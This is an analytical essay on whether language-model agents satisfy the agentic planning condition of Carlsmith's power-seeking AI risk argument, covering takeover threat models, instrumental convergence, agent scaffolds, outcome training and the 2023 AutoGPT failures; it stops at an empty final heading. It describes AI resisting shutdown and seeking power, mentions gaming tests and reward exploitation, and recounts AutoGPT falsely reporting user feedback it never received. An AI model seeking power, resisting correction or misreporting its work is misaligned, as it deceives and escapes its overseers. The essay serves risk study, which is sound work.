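# Whether language-model agents meet the agentic planning condition of the power-seeking AI risk argument

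## What does the agentic planning condition require, and why does the argument need it?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. On its own it only produces text. Developers turn it into a language-model agent by adding software that lets it run tools, keep notes, see the results of its actions and act again. People now use such agents to write software, operate web browsers and do research. Whether these agents make plans and carry them out matters because one of the best-known arguments that AI could permanently take power away from humanity applies only to systems that do.

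Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave that argument the form that others still work from. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and built on earlier writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. An existential catastrophe, in his usage, is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His six premises run as follows. By 2070:

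1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
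5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He calls the figures unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%.

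Premise 1 introduces all three properties, and the later premises are about systems that have them. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Strategic awareness means having a model of the world broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. A strategically aware system could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. Agentic planning leads the system to act on this knowledge.

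The argument does not cover a system that lacks any one of these properties, but such a system is not necessarily safe. Carlsmith accepts that systems outside his definition might also seek power, and he would add a percentage point or two to his risk estimate for scenarios that do not fit his premises. He also leaves out the harm that people could do with a powerful AI system that has no plans of its own.

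The argument doesn't require today's agents to plan, since premise 1 is about what becomes feasible by 2070. If they do plan, that establishes one part of premise 1. It also reduces the doubt about premise 2. Carlsmith gave that premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because useful work might turn out not to need planning and strategic awareness.

### Why planning matters

Carlsmith worries about a system that would resist people's efforts to contain the damage it does. A crashed plane does no further damage, and nuclear contamination can spread but doesn't resist cleanup. His reason for expecting resistance from a machine that nobody designed to resist is instrumental convergence, the idea that power, such as money, computing capacity and freedom from being switched off, is useful for almost any objective. A system that works out the consequences of its actions can discover this and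 act on it.

The argument infers power-seeking from three premises: the system has an objective, its model of the world correctly represents that more power would help achieve that objective, and it chooses actions for their expected consequences. Other things being equal, such a system will choose some actions that gain power. The inference fails without the third premise. An encyclopaedia, for example, contains a good account of how money buys influence, but it doesn't pursue money because it doesn't choose actions. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith said that the worry needs both planning and strategic awareness to get "off the ground". *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* includes the same condition in its definition of an attempted takeover, which requires a system to choose a plan partly because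 it predicts that the plan will help it take over.

Carlsmith's contrast case is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms, and people may die as a result. However, the system does not hack into extra computers to improve its routing or resist correction, so engineers can fix it.

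Power-seeking probably doesn't require planning, as one of Carlsmith's examples illustrates. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned anything for handling the objects. The hiders still learned to lock blocks in place as barriers, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith treats this as a rudimentary case of acquiring resources, but concedes that it is unclear how much planning the players were doing. Reward over many rounds could have produced the habit without any foresight. The difference between habit and planning would appear in a situation that training never covered, where a habit may be useless but a planner can see what a resource is good for the first time it comes across one.

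Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that does not require planning. If a system has reliably brought about some outcome across many complex circumstances, one might expect it to keep doing so in a new circumstance where that means gaining power. He is open to this version but thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on planning. He sets aside systems that value power for its own sake.

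Planning could lead a system to seek power, but a system that can plan won't necessarily do so. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This distinction seems right, so showing that an agent plans would leave most of the argument still to be made.

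### The definition and its standard

Carlsmith applies the term "agentic planning" to a system that "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and does so "on the basis of models of the world". His paradigm cases are human, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to fell a tree and then felling it. He contrasts these with pulling a hand off a hot stove, which serves a purpose but looks like a reflex. He suspects that much of human life is more like that reaction than like planned action.

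He describes this kind of thinking in two steps. The thinker (a) uses a model of how actions cause outcomes, and (b) selects the actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. Some computer programs carry out these steps literally, either by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring the results or by reasoning backwards from the desired end.

Psychologists and philosophers can argue about whether people actually follow these two steps, but Carlsmith does not want his case to depend on the answer. What matters to him is that people come "close enough" to the steps for others to predict their behaviour by assuming them. He applies the same test to machines. A system counts as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever algorithm runs inside. This predictive standard answers one quick objection, that language models cannot plan because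 they only predict text one piece at a time. Carlsmith notes that all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, so being built from such steps does not settle whether a behaviour resembles planning a trip.

Carlsmith's standard resembles that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has beliefs and desires if and only if one can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* compares the two approaches, but it takes Carlsmith's 2021 definition to be about internal structure and finds the predictive approach only in his later work. That reading overlooks the "close enough" clause, which was already there in 2021. The essay's conclusion that Carlsmith is not trying to take sides on what agency really is has better support. He wants to forecast behaviour, and he can use evidence from inside a system if it improves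 the forecast.

Such evidence may well be needed, because the planner hypothesis could predict a system's behaviour in some circumstances and fail in others. A system that had memorised ten thousand good plans would behave just like a planner on those ten thousand problems but might fail on the next one. The risk argument is about what systems would do with new opportunities, so it needs the hypothesis to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and success on familiar tasks is only weak evidence that it does.

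Much of what people associate with agency is absent from the condition. Carlsmith does not require:

- an explicitly represented objective function, or behaviour that one can usefully describe as maximising expected utility;
- objectives that are simple, long-term or constant from one circumstance to the next;
- planning in every circumstance;
- objectives that persist between tasks;
- physical action, or any particular set of options (a system that can only answer questions may qualify);
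- learning on the job, or the ability to modify itself;
- parts that themselves plan, since a whole can plan when its components do not;
- any easy way for an observer to tell.

For language-model agents, the item about persistence matters most. An agent that waits for an assignment, works on it and stops does what Carlsmith calls "episodic" planning, which is enough to meet the condition. Open-ended planning, for objectives that carry over from one task to the next, would make a system more worrying, but its absence is no reason to say that the system does not plan. The last item is that planning can be hard to detect. If so, failing to detect it is weak evidence that it is missing.

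### How Carlsmith sorts the cases

MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns a model of a game such as chess, Go or an Atari title and uses it to plan moves, counts as an agentic planner. So do its predecessors AlphaGo and AlphaZero and, as far as Carlsmith understood them in 2021, various self-driving cars. Thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random do not count. A forest fire is excluded because it has no model of the result it brings about. Some proposed definitions would still make it an agent, because it repeatedly brings about the same kind of result over varied ground and despite obstacles.

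Carlsmith left it undecided whether two systems meet the condition. The first is AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft and carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play. He thought it an open question whether AlphaStar does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its moves and acting in light of them. Long, competent performance is therefore not enough by itself to meet the condition. The second is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He wrote that such a system might plan while producing text, but that people could not necessarily tell whether it did from the text they had seen.

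Carlsmith explicitly says that generating a plan is not enough to meet the condition. Given the opening words of a document that presents an excellent business plan, a language model may well write the plan. It still fails the condition, because it did not use the plan to select its own outputs in pursuit of an objective. It does not pick its words by predicting what they will cause and comparing that with what other words would cause. In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes being capable of planning from behaving in a way that planning drives. People can also plan, but much of what they do is not the result of planning.

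### Four parts, and what would count as evidence

Carlsmith's definition contains four requirements, though he does not number them. A system must have a world model, choose actions by their predicted outcomes, carry out those actions, and have an objective. Evidence that a system meets one requirement is often no evidence that it meets another. A thermostat and an AlphaZero-style chess program show how the requirements differ.

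Here, a world model is an internal representation of how actions lead to outcomes. The chess program has one, since it can compute the position that any legal move would produce. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the room is colder than its setting, but nothing inside it represents the fact that the furnace warms the room. A language model's correct statements about a subject are poor evidence of a world model, because it may be repeating its training text. Better evidence would be accurate predictions about the effects of actions in settings that the text never described, or states inside the network that track the situation and change the model's answers when researchers alter them.

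The plan generator lacks selection by predicted outcome, which is probably the hardest of the four to establish. The thermostat doesn't select this way either. If an electrician wires it to an air conditioner by mistake, the room gets colder, the thermostat keeps signaling for heat, and the air conditioner keeps running. The chess program chooses moves by computing where they will lead, so if its scoring is reversed to count a loss as a win, it starts giving away its pieces, even though its knowledge of how pieces move is unchanged. In the useful experiments on language-model agents, the experimenter changes what an action would cause, holds the rest of the situation fixed, and sees whether the agent's choice changes. An experimenter can also interfere with the agent's predictions and check whether its choices get worse. A well-written plan at the top of an agent's output can't substitute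 for either test, because the agent might have done the same things without it.

Executing a plan is easy for a simple machine such as a thermostat, but it is a serious demand on an agent with a hundred steps ahead of it. In his later essay, Carlsmith requires enough coherence over time that the system carries out the plan it chose without dropping or undermining it for some other priority. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* draws on the philosopher of action Michael Bratman, who holds that human intentions have inertia: once formed, they stay in force until the person has a reason to reconsider. A system could have an accurate model and firm preferences and still lack anything like this. Evidence would come from whether agents finish long tasks and what they do when a step fails. A planner should repair or replace its plan, while a system without a plan will tend to drift or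 repeat itself. Execution need not be perfect, since people resolve to go to the gym every day and then do not go, as Carlsmith remarks, and nobody concludes that people are unable to plan.

The objective supplies the criteria in step (b). For the chess program, it is winning. An objective helps explain a system's behavior when it accounts for a change of means, so the natural test is to block one route and see whether the system finds another to the same result. A thermostat fails this test. In casual speech we can say its objective is a room at 20 degrees, but it has only one means of getting there, and if the furnace breaks, it does not switch to a heater. The objective must also be distinguishable from the world model. Carlsmith imagines a system that trades shares for profit and loses money because it was wrong about a price. The fault is in its world model rather than its objective.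 If it had been pursuing something other than profit, the same loss would need a different explanation. He admits that he has no rigorous way of drawing this line in general, and it will often be blurred with language models, whose objectives come from some mixture of training and instruction.

The chess program therefore meets every part of the agentic planning condition but poses no threat. It models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness and can't form plans that involve money, computers or people. The condition would be too easy to meet if the argument relied on it alone, but the argument also requires the other two properties.

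### The 2021 verdict and a warning about the concepts

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that the AI systems of the day were "some combination of non-agentic-planning and strategically unaware". He did class MuZero and AlphaGo as planners, but they planned only within games. Systems like GPT-3 had been trained on text about many areas of human life, but he wrote that even if their models of the world were good enough, they would have to use those models in making plans to meet his conditions. He saw no system that clearly combined agentic planning with strategic awareness.

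He also names "muddyness" about concepts like planning and agency as one of the most likely ways for arguments of this kind to mislead, and he later explains how this could happen. The argument needs a sense of "planning" strong enough to support the prediction that a system will seek power by default if it is planning in pursuit of a flawed objective, power would serve that objective, and the system's model puts it in a position to recognise this. A weaker sense may not support that prediction, so it would be a mistake to use the weak sense to decide whether a system qualifies and the strong one to predict what it will do. For example, someone might watch an agent write a to-do list and tick off the items, call this planning, and infer that the agent would resist being switched off. Calling it planning could be reasonable, but that wouldn't justify the inference.

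Carlsmith gives a related caution about inferring abilities from tasks. People often argue that because humans use some capacity to do a job, a machine that does the job must have that capacity too. He considers the track record of such claims "quite poor". He notes that one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, yet it was unclear whether the GPT-3-like systems that wrote code did any.

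He has since changed his view of existing systems. In the later essay, he says that in his opinion current AI agents can already plan, behave in ways driven by their planning, carry out their plans coherently enough and care about outcomes in the world, "at least in weak forms". He finds it harder to say whether they consider plans that involve seeking power, or whether they care about outcomes far enough in the future for power to be worth having. The qualification matters a good deal given his earlier warning, because an agent could satisfy all four parts of the condition too weakly for the prediction about power-seeking to follow. Only evidence about how particular agents behave, and why, can show how strongly they satisfy them.

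## How do scaffolds and training on outcomes turn a language model into an agent?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model learns its probabilities from text that people wrote, so *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this first stage of training as behaviour cloning, which means learning to copy a demonstrator.

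Suppose someone asks such a model how to fix a broken program, and it writes a sensible five-step plan. Nobody carries out the first step, so the model can't find out whether a later step is wrong. It wrote those steps because similar text tends to follow such a question. On this evidence, the model is at most a plan generator, although Carlsmith allows that training a system hard enough to predict text could produce planning inside it that its designers did not expect.

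### Giving the text consequences

The simplest way to make the text matter is to put the model in a loop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sets out the version that most later agents follow. At each step the model sees a context, the record of everything it has done and observed so far. An ordinary game-playing agent would choose its next move from a set A of actions such as "open drawer 2". ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language, so the model can also write a thought. An action changes the environment and brings back an observation, while a thought only adds to the context, so it can affect the world only by changing what the model writes afterwards.

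Yao and colleagues got their main results by putting one to six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without training it further. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, such as finding a desk lamp and examining a sheet of paper under it. With its best set of examples, the model completed 71% of 134 new games. With the thoughts deleted from the examples, its best result was 45%. An earlier program, trained to imitate 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task, completed 37%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30% without thoughts and about 60% for expert human shoppers.

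*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the model acted better because it had planned. It attributes the success in games like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and finds that performance is sensitive to changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms. If that is right, the 2022 system was mostly adapting a solved example to a similar case, and there would be little reason to call it a planner. Yao and colleagues themselves reported that the model sometimes repeated its last thought and action over and over, failing to find a different next step, which is consistent with this explanation.

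*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some instructions and a list of tools. The most important tool is the shell, which lets the model run commands on the computer. If the model's reply calls a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model replies to the user without calling a tool.

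### Memory, task lists and subagents

Codex sends the whole conversation again with every query because the model retains nothing between queries. The agent can use information from earlier steps only if the scaffold includes it in the new query. The conversation must also fit within the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach that limit within a single task, so Codex compacts the conversation when it passes a certain length, replacing it with a much shorter stand-in.

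Compaction can lose details that later steps need, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know in advance which details those will be. The scaffold it describes keeps a complete log outside the context window, and the agent can reread parts of it. Anthropic also gives its Claude models a memory tool that writes notes to files, which remain available in later sessions.

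Codex also has a tool for updating a written task plan. Like a thought in ReAct, an update changes only what the model will read next, but it keeps the plan available to the model after many other steps. In a language-model agent, a text record like this supplies some of the inertia that Bratman attributes to human intentions.

Finally, an agent can delegate work to subagents, which are further runs of a language model, each with its own context and assignment. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a research system in which a lead agent divides up a query and gives each subagent an objective, an output format and advice about sources. The lead agent first saves its plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, can direct up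 to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps without predefined roles or workflows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. These numbers show how much activity a system can coordinate, but they are weak evidence of how well it plans.

### A bug repair, step by step

This example is invented, but a current coding agent could easily produce something like it. An online shop has a pricing error.

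| What happens | Where a part of the condition would appear |
|---|---|
| The user writes that large discount codes produce negative totals, and asks for a fix. The scaffold adds this to the prompt. | Objective: stop customers seeing negative totals |
| The model writes that a discount larger than the price would push the total below zero, and asks to search the code for "discount". | World model: a claim about what causes the fault |
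| The scaffold runs the search and returns a line that subtracts the discount with no lower limit. | None (this is an observation) |
| The model compares two repairs. Rejecting oversized codes when the customer enters them would fail if the customer later removed an item, so it edits the calculation to stop at zero. | Selection by predicted outcome |
| The model asks for the tests. One fails, because refunds use the same calculation and need negative totals. | None (this is an observation) |
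| The model restores the calculation, puts the limit in the checkout page instead and reruns the tests, which pass. | Execution: the plan survives a failed step in a revised form |
| The model tells the user what it changed and asks for no further tool. The loop ends. | None (the planning was episodic) |

The table shows where each part might be found, but doesn't establish that it is there. The comparison of two repairs is the most doubtful entry, since programmers often write such comparisons before an edit and the model may only have been copying them. An experimenter could test this by changing the shop so that rejecting codes when they are entered became the better repair, then checking whether the agent switched to it.

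A scaffold lets a language model plan but doesn't ensure that it will. In 2023, AutoGPT had a loop, tools and memory, but it still tended to get stuck. Much of the change since then has been in how models are trained.

### Rewarding the result

In outcome training, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the results, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a case in unusual detail. The researchers began with a base model that had learned to predict text and skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model might discover.

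For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against test cases. An attempt could earn reward for being correct and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required markers, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scores each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt *i* earned reward rᵢ, its advantage is

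Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation. Say that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0 (leaving aside the reward for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model so that the tokens in the correct attempts become more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. On an easier question, where 12 attempts succeed, a correct one gets only +0.58 and a wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing about how to solve the problem.

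Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of an attempt. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer. It rechecked its work more often and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers interpret this as the model spontaneously developing problem-solving strategies. That seems a fair description of the behaviour, since nobody had shown the model how to recheck a proof. But the training formula would produce the same change if rechecking were merely a routine that happened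 to lead to more correct answers.

R1-Zero was an experimental model whose output mixed languages and was hard to read. For the version meant for users, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, another round of imitation, and rewards for answers that people would prefer. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit faults in the reward. Reasoning models of this kind therefore result from both imitation and outcome training.

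### From single answers to whole episodes

R1-Zero wrote an answer, received a score and started on another question. Its environment didn't respond to anything it did while working on the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a decision problem with a single step, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one reward. Training on whole episodes involves many steps. At each step, the agent sees only part of the state of the world. It writes text or calls a tool, the state changes in a way that depends on what it did, and it then sees part of the new state. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less.

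Training on episodes can reward an agent for finding things out. Reading a file, for example, brings no reward by itself, but it may let the agent write a correct repair twenty steps later. Training on episodes can also penalise an early mistake that ruins later steps. Training on isolated answers can do neither, because the model has nothing to find out and there are no later steps.

Developers have built such training on a large scale. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), an agent gets a real bug report, a copy of the faulty code and a shell. It has to find and fix the fault, and it succeeds if the edited code passes a hidden set of tests. DeepSeek built similar environments for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) by searching millions of reported problems and their fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also used an AI agent to build 1,827 environments for more general tasks, such as planning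 a trip. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes running the training inside the scaffold, with 64 attempts at each of 16 problems in every batch.

The longer an episode is, the harder it is to tell which actions produced the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) splits this problem into identifying which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered. Under the simple formula above, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent opens six irrelevant files and then fixes the bug, training also makes opening those files more likely. Over enough attempts, the effects of such detours should tend to cancel out, but a harmless detour could persist for a long time.

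Outcome training explains only part of what agents can now do. *Orchard* (2026) first trained a model to imitate 107,000 recorded episodes from two larger models, after which the model scored 64.3% on a test of software repair. Reinforcement learning then raised the score only to 67.5%. Outcome training seems to have contributed more to *Orchard*'s agent for operating screens. After training in its environment, this small model substantially outperformed the much larger model that had been its teacher, which imitation alone would not normally achieve.

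### Planning or habit?

Imitation training and outcome training reward different things, and this is the difference that matters for the planning condition. Imitation training rewards a model for writing "first I will reproduce the bug" wherever a demonstrator would have written it, whether or not the sentence influences what follows. Outcome training doesn't reward the sentence itself, but it strengthens the habit of writing a plan if doing so makes success more likely. If writing a plan makes no difference, outcome training does not specifically favor keeping the habit.

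Outcome training makes real planning more likely than imitation alone did, though perhaps by less than one might think, because it rewards whatever produces the result. That could be predicting what each repair would do, following a habit such as "run the tests, open the file named in the error message, change the line it mentions", or gaming the tests. The same difficulty arose with the players in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game.

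Carlsmith thinks planning is especially valuable in complex and unfamiliar environments that offer few chances for trial and error. Outcome training offers an enormous number of such chances, and so does the daily work of a coding agent, which can run the tests, see them fail and easily try something else. His argument for the usefulness of planning therefore gives less reason to expect it from a coding agent than from an agent that has to get a business negotiation right the first time.

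However, a habit that works in one program will often fail in another, so an agent that trains on thousands of different programs needs habits general enough to cope with code it has never seen. Some developers deliberately make the training tasks more varied. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on more than 150 simulated sets of tools while randomising the names of the tools and their settings, so that the model could rely less on what it had memorised. A collection of habits that adapts well enough to new circumstances will satisfy Carlsmith's predictive standard, but the training method does not show whether any particular agent's habits adapt that well.

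### The model or the whole system?

Carlsmith's account suggests treating the language model and its scaffold as a single system when asking whether an agent plans. He imagines using several separate systems to automate the long-term strategy of a company's chief executive. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans that the predictor will rate highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for still other systems. None of these systems needs to be trying to increase the company's earnings by legal and ethical means. Carlsmith nevertheless says that the combination, by design, shows agentic planning and strategic awareness with respect to that objective.

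Some language-model agents come close to this arrangement. In *Orchard*, adding a second model to rank the agent's attempts at software repair raised the score from 69.7% to 73.0%. The first model proposes repairs and the second predicts which is best, so both contribute to the selection. More often, though, a single language model does all the jobs in Carlsmith's example, and the scaffold only runs commands and keeps records. If such an agent selects actions by their predicted outcomes, most of the selection must happen in the model. The system can still meet the agentic planning condition where the model alone would not, because the scaffold lets the model carry out the actions it selects and observe the results.

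A system should not be credited with planning that its programmer did. If a programmer writes a script that always searches, then edits, then tests, the order of those steps is the programmer's plan. In Carlsmith's example, the designers fix the division of labour but leave the strategy to the system. Kimi K2.5 decides how to divide a task, and Moonshot trains the lead agent to do this while leaving the subagents unchanged.

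A newer model may also not need parts of a scaffold that an older model needed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so its engineers added resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so it did not need the resets. Changes to a scaffold can still affect performance considerably. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) reports that adding a guide to Codex raised the share of checks it passed on four long programming tasks from 29.9% to 37.1%. A test result therefore applies to a particular model in a particular scaffold, and either may be the cause when an agent fails.

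Carlsmith says that humans could also be components of a modular system, doing some of its sub-tasks, including oversight, and that this might be a useful check on it. He expects pressure to remove them as the systems get faster. He also notes that if a person's contribution doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does, it may not matter whether a person or a machine provides it. Codex's instructions to the model cover when to ask the user's permission before running a command. These requests act as a check on the agent's plans only if the user reads them and sometimes refuses.

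## Why did the autonomous agents of 2023 fail?

In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave many people their first look at a language model working without supervision, and both mostly failed. The models they ran on are now several generations old, so these failures are a poor basis for judging current agents. But people drew strong and opposite conclusions about planning from them, and enough evidence survives to check those conclusions.

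### Two programs and their task lists

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, had noticed people treating ChatGPT as a startup co-founder. According to Fortune (2023), he first hoped to have GPT-4 run a whole company. He instead built BabyAGI, a task manager modelled on his own working day. He told Fast Company Middle East that he starts on the first item on his list, adds items as they come up, and reorders the list at night. In BabyAGI, the user supplies an objective and a first task, and the program has the model complete the task, add new ones, reorder the list and start again. Nakajima counted 105 lines of code and said he did not mean the name to imply artificial general intelligence.

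AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on March 30, 2023, was more elaborate. Its instructions to the model, reproduced in Weng (2023), list twenty commands, such as searching the web, writing to a file, starting another agent and declaring the task complete. According to the instructions, the model's short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so it should save anything important to a file immediately. Every reply had to contain a thought, the reasoning behind it, a long-term plan in bullet points, some self-criticism and one command. AutoGPT therefore wrote a plan at every step, whether or not the plan affected the command that followed.

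Xiao (2023) noted in *Auto-GPT Unmasked* that Auto-GPT collected 44,000 stars on GitHub in seven days, but that many users found it stuck in a loop, sometimes after running all night. At GPT-4's prices, a full step cost about 29 cents, so a small task of 50 steps cost $14.40 whether or not it succeeded.

Avram Piltch tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI for Tom's Hardware and found no practical use that either handled well. He asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented company and specified that the company collects no user data. After 45 minutes it produced a privacy policy listing the data that the company might collect. When it was writing a Windows tutorial, AutoGPT's next step was to test the draft on a group of users, though it had no way to contact any. About ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback. Piltch asked BabyAGI for five tutorials.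 It kept writing the first one, replacing the whole list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had just covered, until he stopped it.

### Twelve tasks, four agents

These are anecdotes, and the people who reported them chose their own tasks. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, ran a more careful test at ARC Evals, a group (now called METR) that measures dangerous abilities in AI systems. They wanted to know how close agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, buying computing power and copying themselves. They built four agents:

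- GPT-4 with little more than a shell;
- GPT-4 with a web browser and the ability to delegate to subagents;
- a pre-release version of GPT-4 in nearly the same scaffold;
- Anthropic's Claude, also with a browser and subagents.

Each agent tried each of twelve tasks once. The easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to obtain a real student's university login by email (the student had consented). Human overseers intercepted risky actions and overrode refusals, but otherwise gave almost no help.

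Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded, three succeeded partially and 36 failed. All nine successes came from four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. The GPT-4 agent with a browser and subagents completed all four, and the pre-release version completed one.

In the phishing run, the GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions and still failed. It sensibly began by delegating research on the student to a subagent, but it didn't mention the university, so the subagent researched someone else with the same name. The agent then wrote an email based on that research. It built a fake login page from its own written summary of the real one, and the result looked nothing like the original. Finally, it tried to sign up for web hosting with an invented email address and ended up repeatedly clicking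 the wrong element. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that agents could often propose plausible plans and carry out many of the steps, but consistently failed to overcome the difficulties that arose.

### A test that people find easy

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are tedious but not difficult for a person, each with one short answer that is easy to check. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. The person who wrote it needed eight steps and eight minutes to answer it. Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps, Level 2 questions about five to ten, and Level 3 questions any number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

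| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Overall, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a browser) scored 15%. The 15% overstates what GPT-4 could do on its own, because a person chose which plugins to switch on for each question. AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. Its loop helped a little on the easiest questions but seems to have hurt on the next level, where it took longer than people did. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the poor results came partly from the way AutoGPT called GPT-4. Agents that operated web browsers also did badly on other tests at the time.

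GPT-4 with plugins did sometimes adapt. When asked the colour of the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*, it first searched for the colour of the "object". It found that the object was a parachute, then searched for the parachute and answered correctly.

### Voyager

*Voyager* (May 2023) describes an agent that did much better in the video game Minecraft. It appeared less than two months after AutoGPT, so a later generation of models cannot explain the difference.

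*VoyagerVision* (2025) describes Voyager's three parts. One proposes the next task based on the character's surroundings and possessions. Another writes a short program to carry out the task. A critic then checks whether the program worked and, if it didn't, explains why, for example that the character has too little iron to make a sword. Voyager tries again with this feedback and stores each working program in a library. In later tasks, it can call stored programs or combine them into longer ones. Voyager kept discovering new items, well ahead of the systems its developers compared it with, and could use its library to solve new tasks in a fresh world.

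AutoGPT had no equivalent of Voyager's skill library. Xiao complained that AutoGPT couldn't save a successful chain of actions as a reusable function, so a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe would have to pay full price again for a Thanksgiving one. AutoGPT's self-criticism was also weaker than the feedback from Voyager's critic, because the model could write it without checking anything in its environment.

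Minecraft made all this easier. The agent got feedback from the game on what had happened, a failed attempt did little harm, and the agent acted by writing code instead of clicking on a web page. Voyager's developers had also decided in advance that the agent would propose tasks, attempt them, check the results and store the programs that worked, so the model didn't have to plan that sequence itself. Voyager shows that a model of that period could accumulate progress over a long run if the scaffold kept the results and checked them. But the model may not have chosen its actions by predicting their outcomes, since writing a program, reading the error and trying again can succeed with very little foresight.

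### Which part was missing?

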